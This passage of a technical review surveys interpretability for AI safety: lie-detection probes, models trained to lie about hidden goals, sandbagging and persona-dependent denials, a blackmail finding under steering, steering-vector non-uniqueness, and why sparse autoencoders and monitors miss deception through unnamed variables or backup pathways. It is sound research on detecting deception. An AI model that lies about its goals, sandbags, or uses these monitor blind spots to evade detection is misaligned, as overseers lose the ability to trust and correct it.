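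They then retrained the probe on the role-playing data, but restricted it to about 14 of those directions, chosen with the help of labelled sandbagging examples. This raised the score to 0.832. So many probes fit the role-playing data well, and ordinary training had produced one that relied on features specific to role-playing. Yoo and Skapars also tried having a language model choose directions whose descriptions sounded general, which required no labels from the new setting. This raised the score on reports about insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881, but the score on sandbagging reached only 0.662.

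#### Models trained to lie

Prompted lies may differ from lies that a model has learned to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, to behave in a hidden way and deny it. One, for example, treats the user as female but says it has no information about the user's gender. Such a model is a fair test of a detector only if it holds the belief it denies, so the researchers kept only answers for which the model stated the belief in its written reasoning. They also checked that some beliefs carried over to new tasks, such as using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French.

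They tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first is the 2025 probe. The second reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied. The third looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians.

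| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The 2025 probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but its threshold no longer suited the new models. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If that rate had held in the test, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught only about 5% of lies. The same problem arises when a variable is recovered only up to scale and a constant shift, because the cutoff still has to be found.

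A language model that read the reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they might be useful as one tool among several.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results with more data and larger probes. They trained on 152,980 transcripts covering 28 kinds of situation, and in nearly all of these the falsehood is evident from the transcript alone, as when an assistant contradicts the result of a tool it just used. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. They then tested whether this probe could detect falsehoods that no reader could identify from the text.

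The test used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that underperforms at maths. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.75 in the table, because the two groups selected their test cases differently.

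Probing may not have been necessary for this test. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. This simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

The eighth model, which the researchers trained themselves, steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. It denies having this goal to both groups. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that may not "believe" it has the goal. They explain the maths result similarly. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the model's context, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

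Both explanations are plausible, but they make it hard to interpret a probe that doesn't fire. The model might be honest, it might hold the belief only in other contexts, or the probe might have failed. To tell these apart, an auditor would need independent evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that getting this evidence is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some other method can already detect.

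### Two labels that agree during training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how a probe can fail even though the information it should read is still there. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
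| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are then identical labels, so the data can't determine which one the probe detects. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value of the secret bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit could still be decoded. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

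Ordinary validation wouldn't have revealed the ambiguity. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the truth and the other had an AUROC of 0.080.

The remedy, as for the honesty vector that might represent formality, is to collect examples in which the candidate variables differ. Here that means labelled lies, which a developer may not have if a deceptive model has never been caught. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples as the first, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

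The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. This model deceived rivals less reliably than the reward-trained one.

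Jayabahu also used the game to test steering. Adding the better probe's direction to the activations of the model that always lied made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful across the strengths tested. In the instructed model, steering with this direction moved the rate at which rivals got a truthful answer when the bit was 1 only between 0.365 and 0.524, while the direction learned from allies alone moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. The direction that read the truth better was worse at changing the answer. But each test pushed every conversation the same way, which may only have biased the model towards one answer, so these tests can't show whether the model uses the truth.

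### Searching for truth without labels

Developers lack labels for the cases that matter most, so several researchers have looked for truth by its logical structure. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, they wrote one version that ends in "yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "no" (x⁻). They then trained a probe p to minimise

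(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes outputting 0.5 every time, which gives a loss of 0.25. A probe that gives 1 to the true version and 0 to the false one has no loss.

Many other probes also have zero loss. Let r be 1 if the question has some yes-or-no property, such as containing the word "banana", and 0 if it doesn't. If p(x⁺) = r and p(x⁻) = 1 − r, one of the two values is always 1 and the other 0, so the loss is zero. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They also found in experiments that when they added random words to the questions, or the opinion of a character called Alice, the method could pick up the word or the opinion instead of the truth.

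More questions could not help either, because the rival probes fit all of them perfectly. A typical person's beliefs also satisfy the condition, since the person accepts one answer to each question and rejects the other. The human simulator from the SmartVault example is therefore also a solution. Even the right direction is identified only up to sign, because swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss at zero.

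Later work with labels has narrowed the possibilities. According to Jayabahu, Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with whether the statement is negated, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually recover a model's knowledge even when its output differs from it. This is a reason to prefer those layers, though the tendency was observed in particular models and is not guaranteed. The 2026 detectors described above all depend on labelled examples.

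### How many vectors steer equally well?

Researchers usually compute a steering vector as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect on the model's output.

Their main argument is the one sketched earlier about vectors with no effect. A small push of strength α along v changes the model's output scores by approximately αJ(x)v. Here J(x) is the Jacobian for prompt x, a matrix that gives how much each output score responds to each coordinate of the activation. The vectors v₀ with no effect are those for which J(x)v₀ = 0, and together they form the null space of J(x).

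It is unclear how large this set is in a real model. A typical model has about 4,000 coordinates per activation and scores for about 50,000 tokens, so the null space could contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect it to be large in practice because a model's outputs vary in relatively few ways, but they didn't measure it. If some directions have a tiny effect instead of none, vectors that differ along them are only approximately interchangeable.

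The same v₀ must also leave the output unchanged on every prompt. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the output on one prompt depends on their sum, so J₁ = (1, 1). The vectors v = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1) both raise the output by 2. On a second prompt, the output depends on the difference, so J₂ = (1, −1). There, v raises the output by 2 but v′ doesn't change it. Every nonzero vector changes the output on at least one of the two prompts.

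Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue that one could change the coordinates of an activation and adjust the later weights to compensate. They acknowledge that they can't construct such a change for a frozen model without retraining. An engineer steering a frozen model works in fixed coordinates, so this argument has little bearing on which vector to use.

#### The perturbation experiments

They tested their prediction on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for formality, politeness and humour. They added a random orthogonal vector to each one, then generated ten answers to each of 100 prompts with the original and the altered vector. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with a formula based on marker words, sentence length and style.

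Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama, and no trait exceeded 0.12. They conclude that the original and altered vectors are equivalent for practical purposes.

The experiments are weaker evidence than these small numbers make them seem. The researchers sized the random addition so that the altered vector had about the same length as v. Adding a vector at right angles to v always increases the length, so unless they shrank the sum afterwards, keeping the length within 5% would limit the addition to about a third of the length of v. The altered vector would then point within about 18 degrees of the original, so similar results would be unsurprising.

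The control that used the random vector alone raises a more serious problem. Steering with that vector achieved between 95.9% and 100.6% of the original vector's score. If the random vector lay in the null space, steering with it would have no effect, so the original vector must have had almost none either. If the random vector did change the style of the answers, it wasn't in the null space. Neither possibility supports the proposed explanation. Perhaps steering at the strength used barely changed the scores.

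By the researchers' own criterion, the two sets of scores should also have been highly correlated if the vectors were equivalent, but the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41. The argument that steering vectors can be non-unique is still sound where a shared null space exists, but these experiments don't show how many interchangeable vectors a real model has.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also list conditions under which a steering vector would be identifiable, up to order and scale. These include statistically independent traits that combine linearly, a vector with few nonzero coordinates, and data from several contexts in which the true effect stays the same while other correlations change. The two-prompt example shows why varied contexts help. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave a full comparison of these conditions to future work.

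### If control is all that matters

If vectors v and v′ produce the same outputs in every situation where the model will run, an engineer who wants a politer model can use either one. The pragmatists are right that identifying the "true" politeness direction adds nothing in this case.

The choice of vector starts to matter when the kind of prompt or the steering strength changes. In the two-prompt example, an engineer who tested only on the first kind of prompt would have no reason to prefer v to v′, but v′ would fail on the second kind. Two vectors that have the same effect at low strength can also have different effects at higher strength, because the null-space argument covers only small changes.

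Showing that two vectors score equally on one behaviour is also a weaker result than showing that they produce the same outputs. Two vectors might make a model equally polite while only one makes it agree with everything the user says. In Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, several directions stopped the model from remarking on tests, but only some of them made blackmail more likely.

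Using a steering vector as a monitor is even riskier. Suppose we measure the trait by projecting the activation onto each of the earlier vectors, v = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1), on prompts where they steer identically.

| Activation | Score with v | Score with v′ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 6 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 4 |

The first activation scores higher on the trait when measured with v, but the second scores higher when measured with v′. We can't tell from steering tests which ranking is correct, because both vectors have the same effect in those tests. A team that plans to use one vector both to suppress a behaviour and to monitor for it therefore needs labelled examples for the monitor, however well the steering works.

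## Can sparse dictionaries find variables that nobody named?

Probes and steering vectors require someone to choose a variable in advance. A safety team that tests for deception, refusal and test awareness will miss any dangerous variable it didn't think of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from unlabelled activations instead. An SAE learns thousands of directions, and people or a language model then read the texts on which each direction is active and guess what it represents. Some of these directions might correspond to variables that nobody thought to look for.

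Many researchers hoped for more than that. They wanted the complete list of features that Olah thought might support claims about all of a model's behaviour. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this hope seems to assume that a model has one correct decomposition into features, and that training an SAE will find it.

### How an SAE chooses its directions

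An SAE is an autoencoder whose code z for an activation x is a long list of numbers, mostly zero. The reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its number zⱼ. The directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has coordinates. In the standard version, training minimises

E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁],

where E is the average over activations, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on them. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in each code.

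Suppose x = (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs x with the code (3, 4), at a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs x equally well with the code 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If the two axes stood for trees and sidewalks, and every text mentioned them in this ratio, the SAE would learn one direction for a sidewalk with trees. It would need separate directions only if trees and sidewalks also appeared separately. Sparsity therefore favours the network's own variables only when those variables occur separately in the data.

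### When is a sparse code unique?

Knowing the dictionary may not be enough to work out the code. For example, a dictionary might contain four directions in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₄ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) then equals both 1.4d₁ + 1.4d₂ and d₃ + d₄. Both codes use two directions and reconstruct the activation exactly, so we can't tell which two concepts are present.

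Classical work on sparse coding rules this out with the *restricted isometry property*. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions. It has the property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of nonzero entries. In other words, D roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes.

If this holds with δ below 1 for all codes with up to 2k nonzero entries, no activation can have two different codes with k nonzero entries each. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries. If both codes produced the same activation, D would map their difference to zero, which the left-hand inequality rules out unless the difference is zero. In the example, D maps the difference (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1) to zero, so the dictionary fails the test.

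Checking the property for a real SAE is infeasible because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 of its 4,096 directions.

When the dictionary is also unknown, uniqueness depends on the data as well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, cite earlier theorems showing that a well-behaved dictionary is the only one of its size and sparsity that fits the data exactly, provided the data cover the combinations of features richly enough. These theorems concern exact solutions, and training may miss a unique solution because finding the best sparse code is computationally hard in general and most SAEs encode an activation in a single, nearly linear step.

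### Does a second training run give the same answer?

Nobody can compare an SAE's dictionary with a language model's true features, but anyone can train the SAE again with a different random seed, which changes its initial weights. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define identifiability as agreement between runs. Let f and f′ be the encoders from two runs on unlimited data, and D and D′ the dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if

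‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

for almost every x, where Π reorders the features and may flip their signs. The definition sets no upper limit on the errors ε_z and ε_D, so what matters is how small they are.

Two encoders can share a dictionary and still assign different codes to the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary built around four directions like d₁ to d₄ above. For any continuous encoder that uses this dictionary, there is another that gives exactly the same reconstructions but activates different features on some inputs. Two teams could therefore agree on a direction for deception but disagree about which conversations activate it. The dictionary in the proof is artificial, because all its directions lie in a subspace of only k dimensions. The theorem shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

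#### Testing only the combinations that occur

Nelson and colleagues replace the classical property with an approximate one that they can measure. They take the features active on either of two randomly chosen inputs and require the inequality to hold only for codes built from those features. To score a set of directions, they compute the eigenvalues of the directions' matrix of dot products and average the eigenvalues' squared distances from 1. Perpendicular directions score 0. The directions d₁ and d₃ have a dot product of 0.8, which gives eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2 and a score of 0.64.

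Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct activations accurately, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, and the mismatch shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The data must also be varied. For each feature, some pair of inputs must share only that feature, no two features may always occur together, and the strengths of the active features must vary independently enough to fill a region of space. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original version of this last assumption was too weak, and they strengthened it.

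The guarantee holds only for the kind of data the SAE was trained on. Real SAEs also have sizeable reconstruction error, so it is unclear how closely two of them would have to agree under the theorem.

#### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues added three changes one after another. The first was AbsTopK, which other researchers had proposed. It keeps the k values with the largest magnitudes, including negative ones, so one dictionary direction can represent both a concept and its opposite. The second, their "identifiable SAE" (iSAE), adds a penalty based on the score for eigenvalues. The third, iSAE-ME, also has an encoder that refines the code in five steps.

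They trained each version several times on simulated data with 4,096 known concepts, and on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. After matching the features of two runs, they divided the number of features active in both codes by the number active in either. The table gives this overlap, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| SAE | Overlap, simulated data | Overlap, Pythia | Overlap, DINOv2 | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
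|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.148 |

The simulated data here are the easier of two kinds, with concepts pointing in independent random directions. On these data the full method is almost perfectly stable, but this doesn't carry over to real models. On Pythia, where each code has 40 active features, two TopK runs share about 23 of them (an overlap of 0.398), although their matched directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.81. AbsTopK alone raises the number shared to about 31. Adding the eigenvalue penalty lowers it, and adding the stepwise encoder lowers it further, to below the TopK baseline.

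Nelson and colleagues present their SAE as both more stable and more accurate than TopK. On Pythia, however, no single version beats TopK on both. iSAE is more stable but less accurate, while iSAE-ME is more accurate but less stable. They attribute most of the remaining instability to optimisation, because the stepwise encoder reconstructs activations best but still gives different results from run to run.

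### Agreement can have the wrong cause

Two runs that disagree can't both have found the model's true features, so agreement between runs is necessary. It is far from sufficient, because any method with a strong enough built-in preference will give the same result on every run. For example, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, always returns the same axes on the same data. But when Peng and colleagues applied it to different datasets, pairs of datasets typically shared about 1% of their axes, so the reproducible axes described the dataset they came from.

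SAEs can also learn matching features because they started from the same random initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in the GemmaScope collection used the same random seed. Another group had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed.

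### What recovery theorems assume

Several theorems give conditions under which an SAE finds the true features. They all assume that activations are sums of a few features, each with its own direction, and they differ mainly in how often they allow features to occur together.

The most pessimistic result comes from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proves that SAEs recover features completely only when the features are extremely sparse, so that an input almost never contains two at once. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions along one axis. If the concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The best SAE returns the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second concept, which was the strongest, looks weak and the third disappears.

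The example is a harsh test of the SAE because the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation as the original strengths. A later layer that reads only this activation couldn't recover those original strengths either. If the question is what information the model still has at this point, 0.2 may be the right answer.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) allows several features per input but limits how often any two appear together. With n features, the share of one feature's occurrences that also contain another must be well below 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 features. Under the paper's definition, a feature can be recovered in several pieces, as when an SAE has separate directions for different breeds of dog. In simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit of 1/16.

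Chen, Sheen and colleagues also prove that a training procedure reaches the correct solution, whereas most such theorems concern only the best possible solution. The procedure adjusts how easily each feature activates. The proof covers a simplified version of it and assumes random feature directions, a very wide SAE and features of roughly similar frequency. On a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a fuller version gave more consistent features than TopK, but the older SAE with the λ penalty was even more consistent in three of four comparisons.

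The limit on co-occurrence is hard to satisfy in language. A text about dogs is nearly always about animals, so these two features break the limit no matter how many features there are. Deception might likewise appear mostly in conversations about money or secrets.

#### The most common features first

Peng and colleagues assume that an activation is exactly Az(x), where A holds M "atomic" directions and z(x) has at most K nonzero entries, and that a version of the restricted isometry property holds. Under these assumptions, if the data contain enough combinations of features, any other well-behaved dictionary that fits exactly must use more than K features for some inputs. If that dictionary is also smaller than A, it must use at least 2K features for some inputs. They remark that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption.

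Real SAEs are probably much smaller than M, so a second theorem covers undersized dictionaries. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features after the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The SAE must come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, with K set correctly, and no feature may nearly always accompany another. A further theorem covers hierarchies such as animals and dogs.

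The number of guaranteed features grows slowly with dictionary size m. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m and the number grows as √m, so a dictionary 100 times larger would guarantee only ten times as many features. Simulated SAEs did much better than this bound.

| Theorem | How features may occur | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
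|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Almost never two at once | Directions never point partly the same way | All features |
| Chen, Sheen and colleagues | A few at once, but any given pair rarely | Random directions, similar frequencies, simplified training | The directions of all features |
| Peng and colleagues | Up to K at once, and often enough apart | Nearly optimal SAE with the right K | The most common features |

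Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in an SAE of size 4,096 had a close match in all five larger ones. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. This is better evidence than agreement between seeds, since both the size and the data changed. But these models differ from the chatbots and agents that a safety team would study, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

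They also found that as the dictionary grows, a feature can stop responding to some inputs that fit its label. With 512 directions, one feature responded to nearly all inputs beginning with "a". With 2,048, the closest feature responded to only 24% of inputs beginning with "ab", because a more specific direction responded to the rest. With 131,072, a feature for "a" again responded to 95% of the inputs beginning with "ab". A monitor built on a feature labelled "deception" could miss some kinds of deception in the same way, and the examples that activate the feature would not reveal the gap.

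### How much do trained SAEs have in common?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They paired features across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

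Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with high accuracy which texts activated it. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

Even with nine SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of features appeared in only one. If each feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Features must therefore differ widely in how likely they are to recur.

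In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the features of 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between. Stable features often responded to phrases or broader meanings, and unstable ones to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Removing unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

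The unstable features together covered much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each SAE picks different axes within a region that stays the same. The SAEs thus recover a group of variables but not its individual members, as in the block recovery described earlier. But the group's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole activation space, so a safety team that knew the group would learn little about any one variable.

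The features that a single run misses may still be important, because the researchers measured importance by average effect on ordinary text. A feature that matters only when a model has a chance to sabotage something would have almost no effect by that measure.

#### More data and better scores

Reconstruction quality doesn't reveal any of this. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to the reference's, but only 2% of their features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. The paper also shows theoretically that more data make two SAEs agree only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique, and a larger sample can't bring about either condition.

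In simulations, researchers can compare the features an SAE finds with the true ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When the features differed widely in frequency, as they seem to in language, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, as one would expect from Peng and colleagues' theorem. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another type of SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

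Readable descriptions are weak evidence too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, and they tested whether the description could be used to identify further examples. In many settings, the random copies and the trained models had similar scores, especially at larger sizes. The likely reason is that each word still has a consistent vector in a randomised network, which the SAE turns into a feature that is easy to describe. The same consistency lets probes succeed on randomised networks.

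Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate trained models from random networks. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, whereas in random networks they stayed tied to one word or a few. A team could use this measure to discard some trivial features, though a feature that responds to many words isn't necessarily one the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the SAE close to random. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a few features had to identify a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. These baselines aren't purely random, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can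 still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point, and the rest of the SAE trains normally. Still, the results show that standard scores barely depend on whether an SAE was free to learn its directions.

#### SAEs against plain probes

An ordinary probe is the obvious alternative to an SAE for finding a concept that already has a name. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probes built on SAE features, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. Google DeepMind also had disappointing results with such probes in 2025, and in the earlier comparison, GemmaScope features matched refusal labels much less closely than a trained probe did.

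### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Kleinberg, Garg and two other researchers replied to such results in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Google DeepMind's team, as described earlier, reached much the same view.

The reply is a good answer to the comparisons with probes, because those comparisons give both methods a labelled concept to start with. An SAE could do worse than a probe in every comparison and still find something that nobody would have labelled. The reply is a weaker answer to the findings on seeds and random networks, which concern whether a discovered feature belongs to the model at all.

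How much that matters depends on what the researcher wants to discover. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes an SAE trained on representations of words in context, combined with the probabilities that language models give those words. The aim is to find narrow, coherent kinds of text on which one model does better than another. If the SAE produces a candidate, anyone can collect new examples of that kind of text and compare the models on them. The result doesn't depend on whether another seed would have produced a different candidate, or on whether either model represents the category internally.

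It is harder to confirm that a model has a hidden internal variable. A researcher would want the feature to recur in other runs and to do better than features from a randomised copy of the model. By then the concept has a name, and the remaining work is the same as for any probe or steering vector. The SAE has provided the hypothesis, which can be the hardest part to find.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers used SAE features to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. A direction derived from a pair of prompts reportedly worked better, which supports the advice against using SAEs to act on known concepts. The researchers already knew about test awareness, so the tests don't show whether SAEs can help discover unknown concepts.

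Failing to find a variable is much weaker evidence than finding one. An SAE may miss a hidden goal because of the random seed, because its dictionary is too small, or because the goal was rarely active in its training data. The last problem can be partly remedied, since Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns the features that are common in the SAE's training data. A team could make the relevant variables more common by training the SAE on transcripts in which a model had the chance to do harm, instead of on ordinary web text. The team would have to guess when such a variable is active, but would not need to know what it is.

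## What partial recovery does not see, and whether the gap can be bounded

A safety team might recover its chosen variables perfectly and still miss harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on them. Suppose the team can read whether a model takes a statement to be false, and raises an alarm when the model asserts such a statement. Harm can get past this monitor in four ways:

- The model acts through a variable that nobody named.
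- A backup pathway takes over after an engineer disables the main one.
- The model encodes the named variable differently on new inputs or after more training.
- The harmful disposition is spread over many variables, none of which looks harmful by itself.

### Harm through an unnamed variable

A model can mislead people without stating anything it represents as false, for example by leaving out an important fact. The monitor would not flag this, even when working as designed.

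The best-known location of a variable may carry only part of the signal, even for a behaviour as narrow as judging whether a statement is true. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this judgement in four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, and in each found one or two neurons that strongly affected the verdict. When they set these neurons to the values they take on a statement of the opposite kind, the model's margin in favour of the right answer fell by 53% to 57%. The rest of the margin reached the output by other routes. Those routes may carry the same judgement in other neurons, so the experiment doesn't prove that a second variable exists. But a monitor attached to the original neurons would cover only about half of the effect.

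New routes can also appear during training. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that further training can restore harmful capabilities while changing the model's internal representations less than harmless training does. The paper attributes this to the many internal configurations in a large network that support the same behaviour. Small internal changes therefore don't show that a model is still safe.

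### Backup pathways

Deleting a component is a common way to test whether it matters, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that this test can be badly misleading. Using 1,209 factual prompts and a model with seven billion parameters, they calculated how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on a different prompt and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. It should have fallen by at least that much, because later layers lose an input too.

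When the researchers disabled one attention layer, later layers compensated. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally push down the leading answer, pushed less hard. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such compensation.

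Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they removed individual attention heads and ran the models on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete, varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports similar compensation in a model whose heads were damaged by deliberately crude 4-bit compression, so removing a head is not the only way to trigger it.

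Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is present before any damage. They varied the signal in the core neurons by degrees, with λ = 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right answer. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution depended on the signal roughly as a straight line:

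E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

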